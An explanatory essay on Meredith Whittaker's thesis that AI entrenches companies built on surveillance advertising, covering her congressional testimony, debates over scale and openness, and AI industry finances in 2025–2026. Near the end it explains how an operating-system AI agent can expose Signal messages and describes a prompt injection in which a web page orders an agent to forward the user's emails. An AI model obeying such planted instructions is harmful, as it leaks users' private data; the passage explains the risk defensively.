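# Meredith Whittaker's argument that AI entrenches surveillance-driven corporate power

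## What does Meredith Whittaker argue, and what did she tell Congress?

Meredith Whittaker is the president of the Signal Foundation, the non-profit organisation behind the private-messaging app Signal, and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of artificial intelligence (AI). She argues that modern AI grew out of the surveillance business model, in which companies collect data about people's behaviour and sell the ability to target or influence them. The companies that did best at this built up vast stores of data and the compute (chips and data centres) to process them. Developers need both to train and run AI models, so the spread of AI strengthens the companies that already have them. Whittaker holds that the gravest danger AI poses to democracy is this concentration of power in a handful of companies, which control the data, compute and market reach that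 AI needs. She considers AI-made disinformation a real but secondary part of the danger.

In this account, the money comes from advertising. A company offers a free search engine, email service or social network and records what each person searches for, watches and clicks on. Its software uses those records to infer what the person is likely to want. Advertisers then pay to reach, for example, people who have recently been looking at prams. This is surveillance advertising, which targets individuals or groups using data that companies gather by tracking them. Better records improve the targeting, so the company has a reason to keep collecting data and to build data centres big enough to store and sort it.

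An AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. To train one, engineers run examples through it, measure how far its outputs are from the correct ones, adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this many times. More examples and more rounds of adjustment generally produce a better model, which is why training takes large amounts of data and compute.

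Disinformation is false or misleading content spread to deceive people. A deepfake is an image, audio clip or video made with AI to look or sound like a real person or event. Both usually reach the public through platforms, meaning social media and similar services whose software chooses what each user sees.

### From Google to Signal

Whittaker formed her view of AI inside Google, where she worked for thirteen years. She told TIME that she first encountered the current enthusiasm for AI around 2013, when the company was retraining its engineers in machine learning and someone asked her to fund a system for predicting genocides. She wanted to know how anyone would define genocide for the machine. She read about AI and soon concluded that it depended on data and computing power that only the richest technology companies had. She calls these companies "the winners of the surveillance business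 model".

In 2016 Whittaker founded AI Now with the researcher Kate Crawford. In 2018 she helped lead staff protests against Google's AI work for the US military and its handling of alleged sexual harassment. Organisers counted 20,000 participants in that November's walkout. She left Google in July 2019, saying it had retaliated against her, which Google denied. She later advised Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (the US competition and consumer protection agency), on how corporate concentration relates to the harms of AI. She has led Signal since 2022.

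That last job gives her a professional stake in the argument. Signal uses end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and recipient can read a message. People have more reason to use it when they distrust companies that track them. Whittaker is open about the connection, and told TIME that Signal is trying to create something that "interrupts the data pipelines". Her appearances before Congress predate the job. At the first, she was still a Google employee, though she spoke for AI Now.

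### The 2019 testimony

On 26 June 2019, Whittaker told the US House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that the AI industry is "profoundly concentrated" (hearing record, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). She said the few companies that control it rely on secrecy laws that make independent testing and auditing nearly impossible, so the public learns about AI largely from the marketing departments of the firms selling it.

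Whittaker (2019), in *Written Testimony of Meredith Whittaker*, attributed the concentration to data and compute, which only a handful of companies had in large amounts. The core techniques, including neural networks, had existed for decades, but the supply of data and compute had changed. Start-ups did not alter the picture, because most of them rented their computing from Amazon, Microsoft or Google and struggled to get data. They scraped the web, bought from data brokers or made deals with hospitals and schools. Jack Clark, then policy director of the AI developer OpenAI, told the same hearing that, by OpenAI's analysis, the computing power used to train certain AI systems had grown more than 300,000-fold in six years, which supports Whittaker's point about compute.

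Whittaker had written that it was "virtually impossible" to gather the resources to build AI from scratch without a big company's market reach, economies of scale and legal latitude over privacy. That was too strong for at least one public institution, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which belongs to the US Department of Energy. Another witness, Georgia Tourassi, who ran a health data institute there, described the laboratory as exceptionally well equipped in data, compute and algorithms. But Oak Ridge was working on cancer records and veterans' health data, and it had nothing like Google's or Facebook's information about what ordinary people do all day.

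The committee's chair, Eddie Bernice Johnson, asked all four witnesses how AI differed from other transformative technologies such as quantum science. Clark pointed to the speed of its progress and deployment. Whittaker called AI "a profoundly corporate set of technologies". She said that hardly anyone except corporations can assemble the data and infrastructure, and that those companies deploy their systems to maximise revenue and profit.

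Much of the hearing concerned biased systems, such as face recognition that fails on darker skin, and Whittaker gave many examples. She also argued that even a completely accurate system for monitoring and tracking vulnerable people raises questions of power and basic freedom. Her written testimony describes a risk-assessment algorithm that US immigration authorities used to help decide whom to detain and whom to release on bond. They adjusted it several times because officers were being too punitive, then in 2017 changed it so that it could only recommend detention. That year they detained over 43,000 immigrants with no criminal history, more than three times the previous year's number. Enforcement policy also changed that year, so the algorithm cannot account for all of the rise, but the case shows that the people who control a system can change its purpose without making a technical mistake.

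She made four recommendations:

1. Require an algorithmic impact assessment before any public body or company acquires and uses an AI system. AI Now modelled this on environmental impact assessments, with public comment beforehand and monitoring afterwards.
2. Make technology companies give up trade secrecy, and any other legal claim, where it stands in the way of oversight.
3. Require public disclosure, by name and vendor, of AI systems that play a part in decisions about consumers.
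4. Strengthen protection for whistleblowers and conscientious objectors inside technology companies.

Representative Jerry McNerney doubted that companies could give up their secrets without losing ground to China and other competitors. According to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, Whittaker replied that she did not want everything open to everyone. She wanted waivers for independent auditors, for researchers studying bias and inaccuracy, and for people examining where companies license their systems. She said that even the existence of a contract, such as one between Amazon and a buyer of its face recognition, is often secret, so nobody can trace a harm to its source.

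In 2019 Whittaker already saw concentration as the problem, but her four proposals were about accountability, and all of them concerned what outsiders may see and say. If Congress had adopted all four, the same few companies would still have owned the data and the compute.

### The 2020 testimony and Daniel Castro's reply

Seven months later, on 15 January 2020, the House oversight committee held a hearing on commercial facial recognition, software that identifies people by comparing images of their faces. In *Written Testimony of Meredith Whittaker*, Whittaker (2020) made a stronger request than before, calling on lawmakers to halt the technology's use in sensitive settings, including policing, health care, education, employment and public space, until researchers had fully studied the risks and adequate rules were in place.

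She wanted the halt to cover companies as well as governments because she thought the line between them was blurred. Her main example was Ring, Amazon's video doorbell. Ring did not yet include facial recognition, though Amazon had filed a related patent application. Amazon had partnerships with at least 400 police departments, whose officers encouraged residents to install the doorbells and could then obtain footage from them. A ban on government systems alone would not stop police from getting footage this way.

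Whittaker called audits and technical standards for facial recognition a step in the right direction but gave several reasons why they would not be enough. An audit tests a system on a fixed set of photographs, which may not represent the population. For years developers tested their systems on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of more than 13,000 news photographs in which 77% of the images showed men and 81% showed people with light skin. An audit also detects only the kinds of failure it tests for, so one that compares results for men and women will miss a failure on the elderly. Building more varied test sets means collecting more faces, often from people with good reason to refuse. She cited a press report that Google had offered homeless people with darker skin five dollars for a face scan.

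Her last objection applies even if the test is a good one. A landlord in Brooklyn planned to replace door keys with facial recognition, and tenants said he had already used video footage to harass them. A system that recognised every tenant perfectly would have made such harassment easier. Whittaker warned that if passing a test were the only check, it would amount to "checkbox certification", which would let a vendor call its product safe and fair regardless of who would use it on whom.

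Daniel Castro, vice president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, took the opposite side at the same hearing. Castro (2020), in *Testimony of Daniel Castro*, called bans and moratoriums "misguided". He listed uses they would put at risk, from faster boarding at airports to checking that a cancer patient gets the right treatment, and noted that San Francisco's ban on government use had accidentally outlawed city employees' iPhones. He instead proposed a national privacy law, wider testing by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), accuracy standards for systems that the federal government buys, and a rule that police need a warrant to track a person's movements with any technology.

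They disagreed partly about the facts. In the hearing transcript, the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)* (2020), Whittaker says some systems were "100 times less accurate" with black and Asian faces than with white ones, and Castro says the most accurate algorithms show little to no bias. Both were drawing on the same NIST study, which partly supports each of them. Charles Romine, who directed the NIST laboratory responsible, said his staff had tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images. Most algorithms wrongly matched black and Asian faces more often than white ones, in some cases 10 to 100 times as often. Some of the most accurate algorithms for searching a database had similar rates of false matches across groups.

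Whittaker's wording was loose, because a hundredfold gap in false matches is not a hundredfold gap in accuracy. Suppose a system compares photos of two different people and wrongly matches them once in 100,000 comparisons if both are white and once in 1,000 if both are black. It is right at least 99.9% of the time for both groups, but black people face a hundred times the risk of a false accusation. Castro's reply was also incomplete. Knowing that good algorithms exist does not help a tenant or a suspect find out which one the landlord or the police department bought, and Whittaker's complaint was that contracts often keep this secret. She also pointed out that Amazon had not submitted its system to NIST. Castro said many cloud providers were absent because NIST accepted only pre-compiled software. He wanted Congress to have NIST test cloud systems too, so he and Whittaker disagreed less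 on this point than it seemed.

Whittaker and Castro also read public opinion differently. Whittaker wrote that communities reject facial recognition once they know its risks, and cited bans and moratoriums in San Francisco, Oakland, San Diego and other cities. Castro cited a national poll by his organisation, in which 26% of Americans wanted government to limit the technology strictly, falling to 18% if the limits came at the expense of public safety. City councils and campaigning tenants are not a national sample, and Castro's organisation asked about slower airport queues and shoplifting, so its poll does not show what people would accept after hearing about landlords and false arrests.

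Better measurements could settle most of this, but not whether an accurate system is acceptable. Representative Mark Meadows, a Republican, told the hearing that he worried less about software misidentifying a colleague than about it identifying him correctly and someone misusing the result. Castro's warrant rule addresses that worry where the state does the tracking, but Whittaker was just as concerned about employers and landlords, whom the rule does not cover. She would stop the technology until someone had shown it to be safe, and wanted rejecting it to remain possible. Castro would permit it and restrain particular abuses. They divided in the same way over an Illinois law that lets people sue companies for taking biometric data without consent. Whittaker wanted other states to copy the law and extend it to government, while Castro opposed any such right to sue in federal law because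 of the cost to businesses and ultimately their customers.

### What was still missing

Whittaker already made the claim that a few companies control AI because they control data and compute in full in her 2019 written testimony. In her 2020 written testimony, she added that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Facebook led in AI because their position as dominant internet companies had given them consumer data on a huge scale and had spurred them to invest in infrastructure. Her example was DeepFace, an early and influential face recognition model that Facebook built with face data from its users' profiles. But she did not identify surveillance advertising in either testimony as the reason these companies had gathered so much data, and that link makes her later thesis distinctive.

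Whittaker also said little to Congress about capture, in which a funder or supplier gains influence over the researchers or institutions that ought to scrutinise it. In 2020 she remarked that the big companies had "helped shape the field of AI" but did not say how, a subject she took up in a later essay, "The Steep Cost of Capture". At the 2019 hearing, another witness, the researcher Joy Buolamwini, came closest to discussing capture. She said that an Amazon vice president had tried to discredit her study of the company's face analysis software, and she asked Congress to fund research free of conflicts of interest through a 0.5% tax on the revenue of six large technology companies.

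At the 2019 hearing before the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, Representative Anthony Gonzalez asked how federal agencies could make sure that tools existed to detect deepfakes. Whittaker agreed that detection needed much more research money. She added that this work had to go "hand-in-hand" with work on the algorithms of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, which she said surface sensational content to increase engagement. She did not yet rank one problem above the other.

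## How does the argument get from online advertising to control of AI?

Whittaker made the link from advertising to AI in later essays, papers and speeches. The full argument has five steps.

1. In the 1990s the United States opened the internet to commerce without passing a general privacy law. The Clinton administration's 1997 framework for electronic commerce left privacy mostly to industry self-regulation, so companies could record what people did online with few legal limits.
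2. The income from surveillance advertising paid for bigger stores of data and more data centres. By 2020 Google's advertising business brought in over $140 billion a year and Facebook's $84 billion, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the fight to reclaim AI from Big Tech's control*.
3. In 2012 an AI model called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its basic method was decades old, and it succeeded once it had enough data and compute.
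4. The big internet companies had more of both than almost anyone else, so they could turn the result into products and hire the people who understood it.
5. AI then produces more data about people. A model that predicts what someone will click on makes advertising more profitable. A model that guesses a person's income or mood from other records creates information that the person never gave. The extra revenue pays for more tracking and more data centres.

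The second step fits some companies better than others. Advertising funded Google's and Facebook's data centres, but Amazon paid for its own with income from retail and renting out computing, and Microsoft with income from software and cloud services. Advertising therefore paid for only part of the compute that AI developers use.

### What "surveillance derivative" means

Whittaker's short name for all this is that AI is a "surveillance derivative". In a 2024 speech in Hamburg, which the magazine HOLO quotes, she described generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) as primarily "a way of marketing the derivatives of mass surveillance". The phrase joins four claims:

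- Origin: today's AI grew out of the data and money that companies gained by tracking people.
- Dependence: anyone who wants to build or run large AI models still needs what those companies own.
- Use for surveillance: AI sorts people, watches them and draws conclusions about them.
- Entrenchment: as AI spreads, the companies that already dominate become more powerful.

Evidence for one of these claims isn't necessarily evidence for another. An insurer could use a model trained on scans from a public hospital to sort people by risk, even if advertising played no part in the model's development. AI could also strengthen Google today even if there were nothing objectionable in its history, because entrenchment depends on who holds the data, compute and customers now.

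### "The Steep Cost of Capture"

Whittaker's fullest early statement of the claims about origin and dependence is *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), an essay for the magazine *interactions*. She attributed the celebrated advances of the previous decade to the big companies' data and compute, as she had in 2019, and denied that they came from "fundamental scientific breakthroughs in AI techniques".

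Anyone who reads a scientific paper can use the idea in it, but a company decides who can use its data centres. If progress in AI depends mainly on data centres, their owners have a large say in who makes progress and in what direction.

Much of the essay concerns universities, where the public might expect to find independent experts on AI. Work on the most prestigious problems requires far more computing than a university can usually provide. Whittaker later wrote on social media that academics can either pay full price, which none of them can afford, or get a discount by working full-time or part-time for a technology company. Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research* lists other ties that the essay criticised. Companies sponsored PhDs and kept offices on campuses, and Amazon partnered with the National Science Foundation, a US government funder, on a programme about "fairness"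 in AI.

Whittaker did not think public money would necessarily help. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body whose members included technology executives, had called for "democratizing" access to AI research. In *The steep cost of capture*, the blogger Akshay Shah (2025) summarizes her objection that seemingly impartial academics help the industry win government funding for AI, most of which goes back to the big companies. For example, a grant for computing may pay a bill from Amazon or Microsoft.

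There is some statistical evidence of this dependence. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large technology firms and elite universities had participated more in the major AI conferences since 2012. The divide therefore also separates rich universities from poorer ones. However, these figures only measure who publishes and are not in themselves evidence of capture.

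Whittaker argued that during the Cold War the US military used its influence over science "to punish whistleblowers, chill dissent, and incentivize complacency", in a passage that Shah quotes. Her references include press reports on two disputes over the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the "Star Wars" plan to shoot down nuclear missiles.

The first dispute began when Donald Hicks, the Pentagon's head of research, said he did not want to fund outspoken opponents of the department's aims. He was most annoyed by computer scientists who took Pentagon money while doubting that anyone could write the software for SDI. According to Physics Today's *Pentagon's R&D chief blasts science critics of DOD policies* (1986), he told a reporter that such scientists could choose to stay silent, and that he was "also free not to give the money". Sidney Drell, president of the American Physical Society,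 found the suggestion chilling because the department controlled about three-quarters of that year's federally supported research and development.

But a senator demanded Hicks's resignation, and Hicks conceded that he had expressed a personal view and that the Pentagon applied no political test to grants. He soon announced that he would leave, though he had also lost a dispute over his responsibilities. The episode supports Whittaker's point about what funders want. It also shows a check that companies largely escape, since an executive who withdraws a critic's access to computing power does not usually have to explain the decision to a senator.

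The other case is weaker evidence. Aldric Saucier, an Army scientist, had accused the managers of SDI of waste and fraud, and in 1992 the Army suspended his security clearance. Lardner (1992), in *Star Wars whistle blower loses his security clearance*, reported that the official reason was that Saucier had falsely claimed a physics degree when he joined 23 years earlier. His lawyer said he had never claimed to have the degree, but Saucier had told a reporter the previous November that he had one. The Army was already trying to dismiss him, so the timing looks like retaliation, but the accusation about his degree may also have been true. Saucier was a government employee, so his case is weak evidence about professors who depend on grants.

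Military funding is a current influence on AI research as well as a historical comparison, because it never stopped. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024) describes the US Department of Defense as arguably the first major investor in AI and traces how military funders and researchers still shape each other's agendas. Companies and researchers probably influence each other in a similar way. Academics who want to build large models have their own reasons to seek corporate computing and don't need to be pressured into it.

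Whittaker warned that technology companies were treating critics much as the military had. She cited a December 2020 news report that Google had told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in papers on AI. That month the AI researcher Timnit Gebru left Google after a dispute over a paper criticising large language models, the systems that generate text. Gebru said Google had fired her, but Google said it had accepted her resignation.

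She also thought that companies neutralise criticism by "funding and elevating their weakest critics". One of her examples was the "AI bias bounty", a cash reward for finding discrimination in a system, modelled on rewards for reporting security flaws. A bounty treats discrimination as a bug in the code, so engineers decide what counts as bias, and scholars who study race and economic power but have no training in computer science have no say. Whittaker asked researchers to start by openly naming conflicts of interest, including their own.

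Gebru later founded the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which raised $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur and other foundations, according to Biometric Update. So critics could find money outside the industry, at least if they were well known. That sum can pay for audits, interviews and scholarship but would not come close to paying for a leading AI model.

### What AlexNet does to the argument

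The claim about origin depends heavily on what happened in 2012. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, three researchers at the University of Toronto, built a program called AlexNet and trained it on two graphics cards, chips developed for video games. They entered it in a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Each program could make five guesses per photograph, and AlexNet missed the right answer about 15% of the time, against 26% for the runner-up. In *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, AI Impacts put the jump at three to six years of progress at the earlier rate, depending on the measure of error. The estimate is rough because that rate is based on only two previous contests.

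The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her team had assembled at Princeton and then Stanford. It eventually held 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Colleagues doubted that so much data would help, and a mentor told Li in 2007 that she had taken the idea "way too far".

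A university group built the model behind the 2012 breakthrough, academics assembled the data, and gamers had created the market for the chips, so surveillance advertising did not produce it. Whittaker later acknowledged part of this in a paper with Varoquaux and Luccioni, *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (2024), which notes that graphics cards let graduate students beat models trained on tens of thousands of ordinary processors.

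AlexNet's win depended on expertise as well as data and compute. Its competitors had the same photographs and could have bought the same graphics cards, but the Toronto group knew how to make the cards train a large network quickly. It also used recent techniques such as dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to keep it from simply memorising its examples.

The claim about who could exploit the result still holds. Researchers had developed the basic design, a layered network that scans an image for patterns, in the 1980s. AlexNet's creators expected better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs [graphics cards] and bigger datasets to become available". Google did not have to wait long. It had already trained a network about a hundred times larger than earlier ones on frames from YouTube videos, and in 2013 it bought the Toronto researchers' start-up.

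ImageNet also depended partly on the technology companies. Li's team found photographs through commercial search engines and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to check the labels. People had posted the photographs online for other purposes, which raises questions about consent, but nobody had gathered them by tracking people to sell advertisements.

### Breakthroughs or scale?

Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, takes almost the opposite view of 2012 from Whittaker's. In Quartz's *There's only been one AI breakthrough*, he calls deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, the only breakthrough in AI's history. They disagree partly about what counts as a breakthrough. Lee means the moment when Li's data was combined with Hinton's methods. Whittaker does not dispute that this happened, but she denies that the methods were new.

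Some earlier history supports her view that data matters. Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* gives examples in which a much older method succeeded after a new dataset became available. A 1994 advance in speech recognition used a ten-year-old algorithm and a three-year-old collection of spoken newspaper articles. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 with a fourteen-year-old algorithm and a six-year-old dataset of grandmaster games, though it also had purpose-built chips. But the data in these examples was newspaper articles and chess games, and no company had to track anybody to get it. Mateos-Garcia, writing for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), adds that many of the ideas behind recent advances came from universities and public laboratories.

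Later researchers have tried to measure how much better methods and greater scale each contributed. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compared over 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. They found that better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, but that growth in compute contributed more to the overall improvement.

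*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the effects of better algorithms and more compute are hard to separate. The innovations it examined made small models less than a hundred times more efficient to train. For the largest models the gain was several thousandfold, and most of it came from the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. The transformer's advantage over the older design grows with compute.

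The transformer is evidence against Whittaker's denial of breakthroughs, at least if the denial covers the period since 2017. It was a new technique, and it made an enormous difference. But it was most useful to developers with the most compute, which supports the claim about dependence. Google also published the design, so rivals could use it, and one of them soon became better known for language models than Google was.

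Shah objects to the 2021 essay, pointing out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral built leading models without decades of private data. He compares the AI boom to nineteenth-century railways, with new and old companies racing to exploit an expensive technology. Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, so a long record of people's clicks is much less of an advantage than Whittaker's account suggests.

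In a 2023 article quoted in The Nation's *Silicon Landlords*, Whittaker wrote with Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of AI Now that "there is no AI without Big Tech". Whittaker had noted in 2019 that AI start-ups rented their computing from large tech companies, and the 2023 article added that almost all of them also relied on those companies to reach customers. Whittaker and her co-authors limited the claim to "the current paradigm" of building ever larger systems, which leaves open whether AI has to develop that way.

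### Why the race for scale concentrates power

In 2021 Whittaker credited AI's advances to data and compute, but a paper by Varoquaux and colleagues sets out to refute the assumption "that performance improvements are driven by increased scale". The two positions are hard to reconcile as stated, but they are compatible if scale produced the most famous results while many useful applications never needed it. Most of the paper's evidence concerns such applications.

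For example, the authors cite a study of epilepsy patients in which deep learning predicted the outcome of seizures no better than logistic regression, a simple statistical method that runs on any laptop. They also describe a robot that serves dishes using a vision model with 11 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They find that performance on several standard tests levels off as models get bigger.

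They attribute the race for scale to how research is judged. Researchers compete on a handful of standard tests, and bigger models tend to win. Reviewers then ask for large-scale experiments that university laboratories cannot afford, so the laboratories turn to companies for computing. They say the computing needed to train a leading model rose from about a day on a games console in 2013 to more than a day on the world's largest supercomputer by 2020. Meanwhile, the price of computer memory had barely changed in a decade.

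The evidence is good for narrow tasks but much weaker for general-purpose models, which have improved enormously since the paper appeared. The paper called general intelligence an "unattainable goal", a judgement that now looks doubtful. Its political concern holds up better, because if large models can do valuable things that small ones cannot, a hospital or university has less chance of avoiding the companies that own the necessary compute.

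### Why openness does not solve it

*Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, a 2024 *Nature* paper by David Gray Widder, Whittaker and Myers West, concludes that "openness alone does not perturb the concentration of power in AI". The paper examines open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download and run. Its abstract, which the law blog barnoldlaw reprints in *AI Infrastructure* (2025), does credit openness with three benefits: outsiders can inspect a system, reuse it and build on it.

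Their reason is that a model is only one ingredient of AI, alongside data, human labour, software frameworks and compute. Someone who downloads a model's parameters may not learn what data went into it, and still needs computers to run it and many more to train a successor. Even the standard software for building models came from large companies, PyTorch from Facebook and TensorFlow from Google. When outside developers improve such tools or adapt a company's open model, the company can use their work. The paper compares this with earlier open-source software, which large technology companies often turned to their own advantage.

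Openness still makes a big difference to some users. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep patients' records in the building, and the developer cannot raise the price of that copy or withdraw it. But the hospital depends on someone else to train the next model.

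## Has the AI industry developed as the argument predicts?

If Whittaker is right, AI companies should come to rely on personal data for income, newcomers should stay dependent on the companies that already dominate, and AI products should reach further into private life. The record of 2025 and 2026 supports parts of this prediction, but it also shows that AI models can do far more than Whittaker's remarks suggest.

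### Do AI companies live off personal data?

In June 2024, Whittaker argued that technology companies would inevitably try to pay for AI models by selling people's personal information, as Axios paraphrased her in *Signal's Meredith Whittaker*. She said a model cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, which put companies under "deep pressure" to earn a return.

So far most of the money has come from customers who pay for the product. OpenAI's annualised revenue (income from a short period, scaled up to twelve months) was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI says its annualised revenue from business customers doubled in the third quarter.

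Advertising brings in a small share of revenue, but it is growing fast. OpenAI launched advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by 31 August their annualised revenue was $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The company's chief financial officer put the figure at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Even the $3 billion figure, inflated by one of the busiest shopping days of the year, is only about 6% of OpenAI's revenue.

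Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, has no plan to sell advertisements. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026), and PitchBook (2026) estimated that businesses supplied about 80% of its income. In 2025 it took in about $3.8 billion by charging customers for how much they used its models and $789 million from subscriptions, according to *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (Jinrongjie). Anthropic has so far paid its enormous computing bills without advertising, so Whittaker's "inevitably" was too strong.

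OpenAI fits the prediction better. It wants advertising to help cover the cost of its AI, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*, and it expects to spend $45 billion more cash this year than it takes in. OpenAI says advertising helps keep a free version of ChatGPT available to more than a billion weekly users, a justification Google and Facebook could also have given for advertising on search and social networking.

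Whether these are surveillance advertisements depends on what the company does with the conversation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how the advertisements are chosen. Software turns the conversation into search queries and into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, then looks for advertisements with similar numbers. A language model also reads the chat and suggests advertisements. All of this runs separately from the system that writes ChatGPT's answers.

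A search engine does something similar when it shows advertisements for kitchens to a person who has typed "kitchen fitters". A conversation with a chatbot usually reveals more, such as the person's budget, the divorce that led them to move and their worry about the mortgage. A company that keeps these details and later uses them to choose advertisements is tracking people as Whittaker describes. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would start using people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise the advertisements on its platforms.

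A company also doesn't have to hand over anyone's data to profit from it. OpenAI's software can choose which advertisement to show, as a search engine does, without showing the advertiser what the user typed. Whittaker's prediction was therefore partly right about OpenAI, although paying customers still matter far more to the company than advertisers do.

### Can newcomers get in?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic began as an advertising company. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. The companies that won at surveillance advertising were therefore unable to keep everyone else out.

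But the newcomers buy much of their computing from those companies. Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for compute, according to Rijo's account of its share prospectus. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its compute commitments to all suppliers at roughly $800 billion, so the three companies account for at least a third. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has to honour these commitments even if its customers leave, which they are free to do at any time.

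Anthropic also sells to many of its customers through the cloud companies. In 2025, 47% of its sales went through Amazon's and Google's clouds, up from 11% in 2023, according to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, an article by 龙玥 (Long Yue) for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn that draws on Reuters. The two companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar. Both invest in Anthropic and also compete with it. Anthropic presents the arrangement as an advantage because their sales forces reach customers it could not easily reach alone. But it also warns investors of possible conflicts of interest, since the cloud companies can see its prices and decide how much compute it gets.

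This gives Amazon and Google influence, but not outright control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that the founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, while Anthropic's strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting shares. Fortune (2026) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia among Anthropic's backers. A supplier without a vote can still raise prices or favour its own models when chips are scarce.

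The largest companies are spending more than any newcomer could raise. For 2026, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet (Google's parent) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The total is up to $740 billion, most of it for data centres and their equipment. Only Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so the spending is better evidence for Whittaker's claim about concentration than for her claim about how that concentration arose.

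Falling prices work against the concentration of corporate power that Whittaker describes. Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than eighteen months later it cost 0.04 cents, or 750 times less. A school or small business can now afford AI capabilities that only a well-funded laboratory could use two years ago.

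These prices are for a fixed level of ability, but the best models keep improving. Building the next leading model keeps getting more expensive, even as last year's abilities become almost free. Last year's model is good enough for tasks such as sorting letters or summarising meetings, but a software company whose competitors use the newest one may feel it has to do the same.

Open-weight models from China are harder to fit into Whittaker's account. They are the best open-weight models available and only months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek, one of the best-known developers, grew out of a hedge fund. But as Whittaker argued in her 2024 *Nature* paper, downloading a model does not give anyone the means to train its successor.

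The Chinese developers, the strongest competitors to the American companies, still depend partly on chips that Nvidia designs and the US government controls. Many used Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, and since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply them with significant computing power. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely. The dependence may not last, since DeepSeek already runs a substantial share of one model's traffic on chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

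The newcomers have therefore ended the older companies' dominance in the best models, but those companies still dominate compute. This supports Whittaker's claim about dependence more than her claim that AI entrenches the winners of surveillance advertising, because two of the most valuable AI businesses now belong to others.

### How can an AI agent expose an encrypted message?

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself across a user's applications and accounts. Google's Gemini, for example, can order food and book rides through other companies' Android apps, as Keverenge (2026), in *Signal is blocking screenshots*, notes. To do this, an agent needs to see what the user sees, and that creates a way around end-to-end encryption:

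1. The sender's phone encrypts a message. Signal's servers pass it on without being able to read it.
2. The recipient's phone decrypts it, since otherwise the recipient could not read it either.
3. The operating system, the software that runs the phone, displays the message. It therefore has access to the same text as the user.
4. An agent built into the operating system takes a screenshot or copies the text, so that it can answer a question or carry out a task.
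5. The agent stores the text on the phone or sends it to a company's server. Signal can no longer protect it.

*Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026), by the anoni.net community, explains that nobody has to break the encryption. The sender may not know that the recipient uses an agent.

Criminals can also exploit the agent. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, such as an order to forward the user's emails to a certain address. The agent reads the page and may carry out the order as if it had come from the user.

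Whittaker has warned about this since at least 2024, when Microsoft announced Recall, a feature that keeps a searchable record of what people do on their computers. She called it "a dangerous honeypot for hackers". Microsoft replied that users could delete parts of the record and exclude chosen apps.

In November 2025 she extended her warning to agents in general. *Signal's president warns AI agents are an existential threat* (Nolan, 2025) reports an interview in which she said that an agent with access to a person's Signal messages "nullifies our reason for being". She said companies had spent so much on infrastructure that they had to keep impressing investors, and so released products without heeding their own security teams. This cost pressure differs from the one she predicted in 2024, and it does not require anyone to sell data. Meta says the AI assistant in WhatsApp cannot read messages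 unless users send them to it.

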